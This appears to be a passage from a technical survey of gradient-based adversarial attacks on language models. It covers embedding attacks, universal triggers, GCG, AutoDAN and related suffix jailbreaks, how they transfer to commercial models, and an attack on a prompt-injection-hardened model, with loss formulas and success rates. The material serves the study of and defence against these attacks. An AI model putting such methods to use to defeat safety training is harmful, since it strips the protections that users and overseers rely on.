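Guo and colleagues tested their method on classifiers that had only a few labels. Making a large language model begin its answer with a chosen phrase is harder, because several tokens have to be right. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, found that Guo and colleagues' method rarely made the chosen phrase likely when a model's safety training favoured a refusal.

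Their own method adjusts the token probabilities directly, without Gumbel noise. After each gradient step, it moves the adjusted values to the nearest valid set of probabilities, which sets many of them to exactly zero. It also limits the spread of the probabilities, which pushes each position towards a single token. In one run, the number of possible tokens per position fell from about 65,000 to about 10. At every step, the method tests the most probable real text and keeps the best so far, so it doesn't depend on a single conversion to text at the end.

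On Vicuna 7B, a 2023 model, this method succeeded on 87% of requests within 60 seconds of computing time. GCG, a search that uses gradients to choose among real tokens, succeeded on 83%, and Guo and colleagues' method on 40%. These figures come from matching text patterns in the replies, which can count an evasive or meaningless reply as a success. Most of the improvement over Guo and colleagues' method came from the new relaxation, while the limit on spread and a variable text length helped only a little.

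Geisler and colleagues still found real text harder to optimise than mixtures, and their search sometimes ran for many steps without improvement. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) similarly criticises continuous methods in general for losing precision gained during optimisation when they finally convert the result to tokens.

### When the attacker never returns to text

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can skip the tokenizer and give the model any embeddings they like, without converting them to text. Since there is no altered text for a person to read, these inputs are not adversarial examples in the usual sense.

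Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, added optimised embeddings to requests that four open-weight models should have refused. When they optimised the embeddings separately for each request, at least 99.4% of the attacks on each model produced a reply without a refusal phrase at some point. This measure is generous because it counts the best of many attempts and does not check whether the reply was correct or useful. For Llama 2, success fell to as low as 68.5% when only the first affirmative reply counted.

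They also compared the attack with fine-tuning, in which someone changes a model's weights to remove its safety training. On new requests, fine-tuning Llama 2 for 50 rounds succeeded 88.8% of the time. A single set of embeddings used for all requests reached 93.6% after 90 rounds and needed a quarter of the memory. Anyone who can run this attack can usually fine-tune the model too, so the attack mainly reduces the computing resources needed for misuse.

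Embedding attacks can also test a model's worst-case behaviour. Every token sequence corresponds to a sequence of embeddings, so if no added embeddings of a given length could cause an error, no added text of that length could either. But a successful embedding attack doesn't show that a text attack would work, because the embeddings that cause the error may lie far from those of any text. A failed attack doesn't show that the model is safe either, since a better search might have succeeded.

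Schwinn and colleagues used embedding attacks to test "unlearning", which is meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. Llama 2 correctly answered 34.5% of 55 questions about Harry Potter, while a version trained to forget the books answered 3.6%. The attacks raised the retrained version's score to as much as 30.9%, which suggests that much of the knowledge was still there.

However, this comparison exaggerates the effect of the embeddings. The 3.6% comes from one attempt per question, but the attacked model got credit if any of its many attempts contained the right answer. When Schwinn and colleagues sampled 100 ordinary answers to each question without altering the embeddings, the model got 27.8% right.

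An optimised input might itself supply the missing knowledge. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) raises this concern about attacks that use real tokens, and free embeddings can hold even more information. The risk was smaller in Schwinn and colleagues' test because they optimised the embeddings to produce an agreeable opening that did not contain the answer. Embeddings built from a quarter of the questions had a success rate of 28.6% on the others.

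None of these attacks works directly on a model that people can reach only through text. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) gives two reasons. Commercial interfaces usually require natural language, so an attacker can't submit an embedding. Models also have different embedding spaces, so a vector optimised for an open model has no corresponding meaning in a private one.

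A weakness found with free embeddings therefore needs a separate test with real tokens. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on models that score the steps of mathematical solutions. A single free embedding raised the scores that Skywork, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, gave to flawed solutions. They then repeated the attack with a penalty that pushed each position towards a single real token. With 100 tokens, the average score rose from 0.24 to 0.95 out of 1.

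The attack with real tokens was much weaker on larger models. The score from the 7-billion-parameter version of Skywork rose only from 0.29 to 0.35, and the score from a Qwen model of the same size fell from 0.66 to 0.44. Tiwari and colleagues think the attack failed on Qwen because the model's overall score is the score of its lowest-rated step, so raising one step's score can't offset a drop in another's.

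## Can one short phrase mislead a model on every input?

Most attacks on text start a new search for every input, although Schwinn and colleagues used one set of embeddings for many requests. A universal trigger is a single sequence of real tokens that causes a chosen error on many different inputs. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to find such triggers with gradients.

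Finding a trigger phrase requires white-box access to a model, but once someone has published one, anyone can paste it in front of their own text without that access.

### One loss for a whole dataset

The attacker chooses a wrong label ỹ, such as "negative", and collects texts with a different correct label, such as positive reviews. The search looks for the trigger t that gives the lowest average loss on the wrong label when it stands in front of every text x:

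minimise over t: (1/N) Σₓ J(f([t, x]), ỹ)

Here f is the model and N is the number of texts. To choose a word for position i of the trigger, the attacker averages the gradient over a batch of texts. If dᵢ is the averaged gradient with respect to the embedding at that position, replacing word a with word b changes the loss by approximately

[e(b) − e(a)] · dᵢ

This is HotFlip's subtraction, with each gradient entry written as a dot product such as e(b) · dᵢ. The attack is targeted, so the attacker wants the lowest value.

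Suppose the trigger is the single word "the", with embedding (0.2, 0.1), and the batch contains two positive reviews. The gradient at "the" is (−0.8, 0.2) for review A and (−0.4, 0.6) for review B, so the average is (−0.6, 0.4). The last three columns show the estimated change in the loss on "negative".

| Replacement | Embedding | Difference from "the" | Review A | Review B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
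| tapping | (1.0, −0.5) | (0.8, −0.6) | −0.76 | −0.68 | −0.72 |
| river | (0.9, 1.0) | (0.7, 0.9) | −0.38 | +0.26 | −0.06 |
| window | (−0.3, −0.9) | (−0.5, −1.0) | +0.20 | −0.40 | −0.10 |

For "tapping", the average is 0.8 × (−0.6) + (−0.6) × 0.4 = −0.72. "River" would help the attack on review A but hinder it on review B, and "window" would do the opposite. The rule picks "tapping", which helps on both.

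### The search loop

Wallace and colleagues repeat this update many times:

1. Choose a length for the trigger and fill every position with "the".
2. Put the trigger in front of a batch of texts and compute the averaged gradient at each position.
3. Rank the whole vocabulary for each position and keep the best candidates.
4. Work through the positions from left to right, measure the true loss for each candidate, and keep the best sequences in a beam.
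5. Repeat with new batches until the trigger stops improving.

For reviews, the search kept 20 candidates per position and a beam of one. A three-word trigger then needs 60 measurements per sweep, out of the 10^12 triggers possible with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Wider beams helped a lot on question-answering models but barely helped on classifiers. Different random starting points led to similar final losses, which suggests that a model has many effective triggers.

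They also tried moving each embedding a small step and taking the nearest word, but this converged more slowly than ranking words directly. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, compared the two methods on a sentiment classifier. The nearest-word method lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 91.0% to 68.0%, and direct ranking lowered it to 8.6%.

### Results on reviews

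Wallace and colleagues attacked an LSTM classifier trained on single sentences from film reviews. They searched for triggers on one set of sentences and measured accuracy on another. They excluded a list of sentiment words from the search, since adding "amazing" to a negative review could change its meaning.

The trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. For negative reviews, "comedy comedy blutarsky" cut it from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers lowered accuracy more. On positive reviews, it was 46% with one added word and 13% with ten.

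They also attacked a classifier that used ELMo. ELMo's word vectors depend on context, so there is no fixed table of embeddings to search, and they searched for characters instead. One meaningless four-character "word" lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%.

### One word that overturns an inference

The effect was stronger on SNLI, where each pair of premise and hypothesis is labeled entailment, contradiction or neutral. Wallace and colleagues put one word in front of every hypothesis. They searched for the word using the averaged gradients of two models, ESIM and DA, and left a version of DA with ELMo vectors out of the search. The table shows accuracy.

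| Correct label | Added word | ESIM | DA | DA with ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | None | 89.49% | 89.46% | 90.88% |
| Entailment | nobody | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.50% |
| Entailment | championship | 0.83% | 0.06% | 0.77% |
| Neutral | None | 84.62% | 79.71% | 83.04% |
| Neutral | nobody | 0.53% | 8.45% | 13.61% |
| Contradiction | None | 86.31% | 84.80% | 85.17% |
| Contradiction | joyously | 73.31% | 70.93% | 60.67% |

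With "nobody" in front, DA labelled 99.43% of the entailment pairs as contradictions. Some of these answers may be defensible. "Nobody a man is outdoors" is ungrammatical, but a reader could well take it as a denial. "Championship" mostly moved the label to neutral, which may also be defensible, because few premises mention a championship.

Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, measured how much this matters in fact checking, where a model decides whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. They ran the same search for single words and found that 8 of the 18 strongest triggers were negations such as "nothing" and "neither". They then added a second term to the replacement rule, using the gradient of a model that scores how similar two sentences are in meaning. With this term, only one of the 18 strongest triggers was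 a negation.

The attack also became much weaker when the search had to preserve the claims' meaning. Without triggers, the fact checker had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.938 on supported claims. Triggers meant to make these claims look refuted reduced the score to 0.060 on average, but only to 0.702 under this constraint. Much of the original effect therefore probably came from changing what the claims said.

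### Planting an answer in a paragraph

Wallace and colleagues also attacked models that answer a question by selecting a span of words from a paragraph. The attacker fixes a false answer, such as "new york" for "where" questions, and optimises the words around it. The loss adds one term for the start of the planted answer and one for its end. The attacker puts this trigger in front of every paragraph, and the attack succeeds only if the model selects exactly the planted answer.

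Triggers found by searching on a model called BiDAF succeeded on 48.3% of "who" questions, 44.0% of "when" questions and 46.7% of "where" questions. Planting the answer without the surrounding words succeeded on 13.8%, 28.6% and 16.9%, respectively.

The paper's abstract gives a success rate of 72% for "why" questions, much higher than the rates in its main results. The figures come from different triggers and models. The set had 155 "why" questions, and the planted answer was a violent phrase.

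| Text added to the paragraph | BiDAF | BiDAF with ELMo |
|---|---|---|
| Planted answer alone | 0.6% | 12.9% |
| Full trigger | 31.6% | 49.7% |
| Shortened trigger | Not reported | 72.9% |

The search used only the ordinary BiDAF model, so 49.7% is a transfer result. To get 72.9%, Wallace and colleagues removed words and punctuation from the trigger and queried the ELMo version to find which shortened trigger worked best. The abstract's figure is therefore the best case on one model, obtained with feedback from that model. On ordinary BiDAF, removing any single token weakened the trigger.

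The words around the answer often worked for other answers too. When "los angeles" replaced "new york" in the "where" trigger, the success rate was 49.2%, slightly higher than before.

Universal triggers can also steer a model that writes text. A six-token trigger made GPT-2 produce racist text in more than half of the samples, and it worked almost as well on a larger version of the model.

### What triggers reveal about training data

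A trigger has to work on any input, so it tends to exploit patterns that the model applies everywhere. In SNLI, many of these patterns came from how crowd workers wrote the data. They received a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label, and they often contradicted the premise by negating something, as in "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) reports that a simple classifier can do well on such data without seeing the premise.

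Wallace and colleagues checked whether their triggers matched these habits by computing the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of each word with each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label))]

If the three labels are equally common and a word is equally frequent under all of them, its PMI is log 1 = 0. If the word occurs only in contradictions, its PMI with that label is log 3, or about 1.1 with natural logarithms. Wallace and colleagues smoothed the counts to keep very rare words from dominating the ranking. "Nobody" had the highest PMI with contradiction of any word in SNLI, and most other trigger words also ranked near the top for their target label. Exceptions included "adoptive", a trigger for neutral that ranked above only 27% of words.

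They also ran the test in reverse, choosing words by PMI instead of by gradient. Adding "no" to entailment hypotheses lowered DA's accuracy to 2.26%, and adding "tv" lowered it to 1.45%. An attacker with the training data can therefore find strong triggers by counting words. The "tv" result is better evidence of a shortcut because "tv", unlike "no", doesn't negate anything.

Triggers had much less effect on contradictions, where accuracy fell by an average of 8 to 19 percentage points, depending on the model. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models associate entailment with words that appear in both sentences. A fixed word can't increase this overlap for every pair, so it can't exploit this association.

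Word counts explain less about the question-answering attacks. The trigger for "why" questions does contain "because", the word most strongly associated with the text just before answers to those questions. But when Wallace and colleagues assembled triggers at random from such words, even the best of 20 did only slightly better overall than the planted answer alone.

Another test cut each question down to its question word, so that "When was the battle?" became "When?". The triggers then succeeded on every "who", "when" and "where" question and on 96% of "why" questions. BiDAF had evidently learned a different shortcut, looking for a span of the right type, such as a date, and only the rest of the question had sometimes kept it from choosing the planted one.

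An attacker can get these patterns from the model without any real data. In *MINIMAL*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) first used the replacement rule to write texts that a sentiment classifier would confidently label as positive. The results were strings of words such as "captivating", "artistry" and "passion". The team then used 300 of these texts to search for a trigger. The one they found, "useless endurance useless", lowered accuracy on real positive reviews from 93.6% to 9.6%, as much as a trigger found with real reviews. Singla and colleagues say that they excluded sentiment words, but "useless" is one, so some of the altered reviews may read as mixed or negative.

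The shortcuts in inference data have persisted since 2019. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers can also predict labels from the hypothesis alone in data written by a language model. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" are still the strongest cues for contradiction in a model given only the hypothesis.

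### Transfer to other models

If triggers exploit patterns in the data, they should also work on other models trained on that data. The SNLI results fit this prediction, since "nobody" was almost as damaging to the ELMo version of DA, which was not used in the search.

Transfer was weaker for question answering. The "who" trigger succeeded on 48.3% of questions for BiDAF, but on 21.9% for QANet, which has a different architecture, 15.4% for a BiDAF model that reads characters and 4.2% for the ELMo version. Wallace and colleagues then searched again using two BiDAF models trained from different random starting points. With the new trigger, the success rate fell to 34.4% on the original BiDAF but rose to 28.9% on QANet, 33.5% on the character model and 7.3% on the ELMo version. A trigger that has to mislead two models relies less on the peculiarities of either one. For the other question types,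 adding the second model gave mixed results or made no difference.

All these models learned from the same dataset as the one under attack, so the tests are weak evidence about unrelated systems. In *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation*, Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025) looked for suffixes of 4 to 10 tokens that work across tasks. They optimised mixtures of tokens on five tasks at once, including sentiment analysis and questions about everyday physics. Models may favour "yes" over "no" before they are given any input, so the loss compares each label's score with its score when the model is given only "The answer is:". Soor and colleagues report that a suffix trained on one small language model, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, also lowered the accuracy of others.

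Universal suffixes also work on a current commercial system, even without gradients. In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) searched for suffixes using only the probabilities returned by a decision model called Jev. The suffixes they found changed its answers on 114 of 264 unseen documents (43%), while a neutral note changed none.

### Are triggers too easy to spot?

A phrase like "zoning tapping fiennes" would puzzle any reader, and simple software could flag it. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) found that its words occur an average of 14 times in the training reviews, compared with 6,700 times for words in ordinary reviews. Specialised detectors can do better. Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, report catching up to 99% of trigger attacks, in most cases with false alarms on under 2%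 of ordinary texts.

Song and colleagues tried to remove this weakness by searching only among phrases that a text generator would produce. Their generator turns a list of random numbers, n, into a short phrase. The attacker uses the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to n to move n in the direction that raises the loss. After each step, the attacker pulls n back if it has moved more than a set distance from its starting point, because distant values tend to produce nonsense. Song and colleagues ran this search from 256 starting points and chose the final phrase based on the classifier's accuracy and the likelihood GPT-2 assigned to the phrase.

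The table compares their triggers with ones they found using Wallace and colleagues' method. It shows the accuracy of an LSTM on review sentences.

| Trigger | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.00% | 82.57% |
| Natural, 3 words | 43.01% | 19.96% |
| Natural, 8 words | 26.95% | 8.55% |
| Wallace and colleagues' method, 3 words | 18.92% | 9.10% |
| Wallace and colleagues' method, 8 words | 15.51% | 2.85% |

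The three-word natural trigger for negative reviews was "combined energy efficiency", an ordinary phrase that expresses no opinion about a film. Natural triggers were somewhat less successful but still made most predictions wrong. They also transferred from the LSTM to BERT, lowering its accuracy by 14 percentage points on positive reviews and 51 on negative ones.

When online workers compared the two kinds of trigger, they favoured the natural one in 78% of their judgements. When they saw one text at a time, they rated as natural 44% of texts with natural triggers, 23% of texts with triggers from the older method and 83% of unaltered texts. Natural triggers are therefore harder to notice, but readers still found something wrong with about half of the texts containing them.

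The study did not use human readers to check whether the phrases changed the correct label, and a meaningful phrase is more likely to do so than nonsense. On SNLI, "he was jailed" lowered accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.76% to 0.06%. But if the premise doesn't mention a jail, it no longer implies the altered hypothesis, so the model's new answer may be correct. Gradients were hardly necessary on these pairs, since the best of 256 random three-word sequences lowered accuracy to 0.36%. They did matter on positive reviews, where random sequences lowered accuracy only to 49.17%.

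The problem of changed meaning is worse in Arockiaraj and colleagues' newer attack, which aims for "sensible" triggers. They kept only words that fit common grammatical patterns, such as adverb, adjective and noun, and penalised phrases that GPT-2 found unlikely. Their triggers lowered accuracy to about 4% on positive reviews and 12% on negative ones. These figures come from the development set, the same kind of data used to select the triggers, and they did not run a human study.

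One of their triggers was "irredeemably disgusting garbage". It is grammatical, but it is also harsh criticism of the film, so a reader might agree with the classifier's new label. Wallace and colleagues had banned sentiment words to prevent this. Without such a ban, simple attacks also work. Adding "bad bad bad" lowered accuracy on positive reviews to 37.8%, and a random search with the same grammar and fluency rules lowered it to 9.0%.

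Plain sentences unrelated to the task are a fairer test. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to propose additions to mathematics problems and tried them on DeepSeek V3, a cheaper stand-in for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. They selected three sentences that could follow any problem: advice about saving money, a fact about how much cats sleep, and a question suggesting a wrong answer.

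On 225 problems, the three sentences multiplied R1's error rate by 1.7, 1.0 and 2.0. The sentence about cats, with the factor of 1.0, had no measurable effect. The paper's headline result is a rise in errors from 1.5% to 4.5%, where a problem counts as failed if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer. Three independent attempts, each with a 1.5% chance of error, would produce at least one error 4.4% of the time, so the extra attempts could explain much of that rise.

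## What do gradients add when the target is a large language model?

To get a particular reply from a large language model, an attacker has to make several consecutive tokens likely. Most white-box methods for this still use HotFlip's first-order estimate, but only to choose candidate tokens.

### From AutoPrompt to GCG

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, adapted Wallace and colleagues' search for universal triggers to study what BERT and RoBERTa had learned. They turned each task into filling in a blank. The model reads a review, a few trigger tokens and a blank, and the word it predicts for the blank counts as its answer. For each trigger position, AutoPrompt scores every token w in the vocabulary by

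e(w) · ∇ log p(y | prompt)

where y is the correct answer and the gradient is taken at the embedding of the current trigger token. This is HotFlip's score without the term for the old token, which is the same for every candidate and so doesn't affect the ranking. AutoPrompt then runs the model on each of the top k candidates and keeps the one that makes the correct answers most likely. It proposes candidates on one batch of texts and tests them on another, which helps to weed out tokens that suit only the first batch.

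Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, turned this search against models trained to refuse some requests. Their method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), leaves the request intact and adds a suffix that makes the reply begin with a chosen target sentence. If x is the whole input and t₁ to t_H are the tokens of the target, the loss is

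L(x) = −log p(t | x) = −Σₕ log p(tₕ | x, t₁, …, tₕ₋₁)

Suppose the target output is "I love rain", and the model gives its three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The loss is −ln(0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 4.6. If a new suffix token raises only the probability of "rain", from 0.1 to 0.4, the loss falls to about 3.2.

Zou and colleagues target only the opening of the model's reply, in which it agrees to the request, because the attacker doesn't know the full answer in advance and a model that has begun to comply usually continues.

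Each round of GCG has four steps:

1. One forward and one backward pass give the gradient entry for every vocabulary token at every suffix position.
2. The attacker makes a shortlist of the most promising tokens for each position.
3. The attacker draws a random sample of one-token replacements from all the shortlists and runs the model on each.
4. The replacement with the lowest true loss goes into the suffix.

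An invented round shows why the third step matters.

| Replacement | Estimated change in loss | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Token A at position 1 | −1.2 | +0.4 |
| Token B at position 4 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Token C at position 2 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

An attacker who relied on the gradient alone would choose A and make the loss worse. GCG tests all three and chooses B, so the bad estimate for A wastes only one forward pass. The gradient only has to put some good tokens on the shortlist. Su and colleagues' test on dense retrievers showed that it is much better at this than at picking the best one. GCG still misses good tokens that the gradient ranks too low, because it never tests them.

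AutoPrompt also tests its candidates, but in each round it tests them all at one position chosen in advance. GCG spreads the same number of tests over all positions. Zou and colleagues measured how often each method made two open models output an exact string.

| Method | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88% | 57% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% |
| PEZ | 0% | 0% |
| Guo and colleagues' token mixtures | 0% | 0% |

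The choice of position mattered less when any compliant reply counted as a success. By that measure, GCG had success rates of 99% on Vicuna and 56% on Llama 2, compared with 95% and 45% for AutoPrompt.

### Keeping the text readable

GCG's suffixes usually look like random fragments, so software can flag them as improbable text. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, avoid this by writing the added text from left to right, as a language model does. (This first author is not the Zhu of *PromptRobust*.) They score each possible next token w by

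log p(w | text so far) + λ · log p(t | text so far, w)

The first term is the model's own next-token score and favours readable text. The second favours tokens that make the target t more likely, and λ sets its weight. AutoDAN also works in two stages. It first shortlists tokens using the gradient in place of the second term, then computes the exact scores for those tokens. Both stages need the readability term, because a shortlist based on the gradient alone often contains no readable word.

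The balance between the two terms adjusts automatically. In this example, the task term favours the second word by the same amount in every pair.

| Text so far | Next word | Probability | Log probability | Task term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weather today is | sunny | 0.22 | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| The weather today is | mild | 0.18 | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.7 |
| The capital of France is | Paris | 0.98 | −0.02 | 0 | −0.02 |
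| The capital of France is | lovely | 0.005 | −5.3 | 1.0 | −4.3 |

The task term affects the attack's choice of word mainly where several next words are plausible. Many words can follow "The weather today is" with similar log probabilities, so the task term decides how they rank. After "The capital of France is", one word is so much more probable than the others that the task term can't displace it.

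Zhu and colleagues report that the resulting texts had lower perplexity than typical user prompts. When they built attacks on a single open model, the readable ones also transferred better to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than GCG's did. However, AutoDAN cannot revise a token once it has moved on to the next, whereas GCG can return to any position.

### How accurate does the gradient have to be?

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, argue that GCG's shortlist confuses direction with step size. If g is the gradient at the current token's embedding and Δ is the step to a new token's embedding, the estimated fall in the loss is

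−g · Δ = ‖g‖ ‖Δ‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the step and the direction of steepest descent. A token can score highly because it lies in the right direction or simply because it is far away.

Suppose the direction of steepest descent is (1, 0) and the gradient has length 1. A step of (3, 4) has an estimated fall in loss of 3, and a step of (2, 0) has one of 2. GCG ranks the first step higher, although it is two and a half times as long and its cosine with the descent direction is only 0.6. First-order estimates get worse with distance, so the second step may be the better choice. TAO-Attack keeps the tokens whose steps have the highest cosines, then samples from them, giving more weight to those with larger estimated falls.

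TAO-Attack succeeded on 100% of requests to Llama 2, compared with 54% for GCG, but it changed the loss as well as the ranking. *Claudini* (2026), which compares 33 attack methods under an equal computing budget, tested TAO's ranking with the ordinary loss. Averaged over five models, TAO's loss was 3.26 and GCG's was 4.43. An automatic search for better settings then lowered GCG's loss to 3.26, while TAO's rose to 3.46, probably because the search used only one of the five models. Both methods had a best loss of 3.26, so better settings can make up for GCG's cruder ranking.

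Even an approximate gradient can be good enough. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) trained a linear formula to predict the gradient from the model's internal activations, which removes the need for a backward pass. They used the prediction to draw up GCG's shortlist and, separately, to move embeddings directly. The table shows success rates on HarmBench, a standard set of requests that models should refuse.

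| Attack | Model | Exact gradient | Predicted gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Qwen2.5-3B | 49.4% | 50.9% |
| GCG | Llama 2 7B | 17.2% | 19.4% |
| Ten embedding steps | Qwen2.5-3B | 72.1% | 18.7% |
| Ten embedding steps | Llama 2 7B | 49.3% | 15.4% |

GCG had no measurable loss of success and ran roughly 1.5 to 3 times as fast, but the embedding attack lost most of its successes. The embedding attack follows the gradient without testing each step, so errors can build up, while GCG catches them with forward passes. However, training the formula requires exact gradients, and Ciosek and colleagues had to fit a new formula for each model and type of prompt.

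### Gradients against search alone

If a rough gradient works so well, an attacker might not need a gradient at all. *Claudini* gives the broadest comparison of methods with and without gradients. Each method had to make the models produce ten random tokens, and the input contained only the text the method was optimising. Random tokens have no meaning for a method to exploit, so the task tests how well each method searches. The compute budget counts a backward pass as two forward passes, and gradient-free methods use only forward passes.

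| Method | Use of the gradient | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | Shortlists at all positions, then exact tests | 4.43 |
| Geisler and colleagues' relaxation | Adjusts token probabilities | 4.44 |
| AutoPrompt | Shortlist at one position, then exact tests | 9.24 |
| Best gradient-free method, a genetic algorithm | None | 10.51 |
| Guo and colleagues' mixtures | Adjusts token probabilities | 11.01 |
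| PEZ | Adjusts embeddings | 11.21 |
| Three other gradient-free methods | None | 12.33 to 15.73 |

Judging by their size, these numbers seem to be averages per target token. If so, GCG gave each token a typical probability of about 1.2%, and the best gradient-free method about 0.003%. Like GCG, some of the gradient-free methods test changes against the true loss, so this testing is not enough when the proposed changes are poor.

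Access to gradients does not guarantee a stronger attack. AutoPrompt and GCG use the same kind of gradient, but AutoPrompt's loss was twice GCG's. PEZ and the method from Guo and colleagues did slightly worse than the genetic algorithm.

This task is harder than most real attacks and probably favours gradients. *Claudini* removed parts that some methods were designed around, so that it could compare the search methods alone. One random search, for example, normally starts from a carefully written prompt and only needs to make the first word of the reply likely. With those advantages, it may well succeed without gradients. Gradient-free methods also work where no gradient is available, and *TROPT* used one against an OpenAI embedding model whose weights are private.

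The experiment also exposed a limit of local search. The methods could use more tokens than the target contained, so an instruction to repeat the target could have solved the task. Only GPT-5.5, one of several AI agents asked to invent better attacks, found such a shortcut. It started the search from the target itself. The researchers excluded this shortcut from the main comparison because it didn't improve the search.

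Another agent, Claude Opus 4.6, recombined published methods and tuned their settings. Its two best designs reached a mean loss of 1.85. One of them was based on a continuous relaxation instead of GCG, so using mixtures of tokens is not inherently worse. On Llama 2, however, that design did slightly worse than plain GCG, with a loss of 4.49 versus 4.15.

### Where to put the tokens and when to start again

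GCG normally adds its tokens after the request. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) also optimised tokens to go before it. This raised the success rate from 45% to 60% on Qwen2.5-7B but lowered it from 94% to 71% on Mistral 7B, so no position was best for every model.

They also measured the model's attention to the added tokens in successful attacks. The later layers attended heavily to suffixes, but when the added tokens were a prefix, most layers attended mainly to the original request. Here too, attention was a poor indicator of which tokens caused the error.

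GCG can also commit too early to an unpromising suffix. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced one long run with several short ones and continued only the most promising, keeping the total number of steps the same. This raised the success rate from 43.7% to 78.7% on Llama 2, the model they optimised against, and the average across seven other models from 52.5% to 69.7%.

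Breadth explains only part of this gain. The usual rule picks the suffix with the lowest average loss over all the training requests, but a low average can hide failures on the hardest ones. Xiao and colleagues also considered the loss on the hardest requests and how many requests had a low loss. When they used the usual rule for the final choice, the average on the other models was only 57.0%. They computed the gradient the same way throughout, so the improvement came from better use of the candidates it helped find.

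### Do the attacks transfer to closed models?

To attack models with private weights, Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco models, using the summed loss over 25 requests and several models. They then tested 388 new requests on commercial systems from 2023.

| Model | Request alone | One suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
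| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column counts an attack as successful if any of the suffixes worked, and for PaLM 2 if any of eight replies complied. The paper's text gives 53.6% for GPT-4, which is higher than the figure in its table. Zou and colleagues suggest that the suffixes worked well on GPT models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers. Longer optimisation eventually reduced transfer, a sign that the suffixes had begun to exploit peculiarities of the open models.

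Later work found transfer to be much less reliable. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) tested 13 open models and found inconsistent results. Models trained on people's preferences between answers were extremely hard to attack, even when the search used their own gradients. Models trained only to imitate good answers refused unsafe requests but were easy to attack with optimised triggers. Vicuna was trained only by imitation, so success against it may be weak evidence that an attack works on models with more thorough training.

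Eddoubi and colleagues' results fit this pattern. They optimised tokens on each of five open models and tried them on the other four, counting an attack as successful if the tokens worked when placed either before or after the request.

| Target | Success of attacks from other models |
|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 52–73% |
| Mistral 7B | 31–59% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 12–28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0–5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0–1% |

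Success depended far more on which model was attacked than on which model was used to optimise the tokens. Tokens optimised on Qwen misled DeepSeek more often (27% to 28%) than tokens optimised on DeepSeek itself (12% to 15%). A failed white-box attack can therefore mean that the search got stuck, even though an effective text exists.

Small changes to a model can also make an attack fail. In *Snare* (2026), suffixes optimised on three base models never worked on versions of those models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The fine-tuning was probably part of the defence the paper proposes, so an ordinary update might have less effect.

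Evidence on newer models is mixed. Xiao and colleagues optimised suffixes on Llama 2 and tried them on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model from 2025. Plain GCG succeeded on 44.8% of requests and their broader search on 56.7%. Their main comparison doesn't include requests without a suffix, so the model might have answered some of them anyway. Ciosek and colleagues attacked Qwen3-4B, an open model from 2025, using its weights, but GCG succeeded on only 5% of requests in one benchmark and none in another. Neither study tested a leading model from 2026.

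Low success rates for standard GCG don't prove that a model is safe. *Claudini* tested Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model Meta trained to ignore instructions hidden in documents. The attacker tried to make it answer with one fixed word instead of following the user's instruction. The strongest existing method succeeded 82% of the time after tuning, and the best methods designed by AI agents succeeded every time. The agents had developed these methods on unrelated models, so the search procedure carried over, but each attack still needed the target's own gradients.

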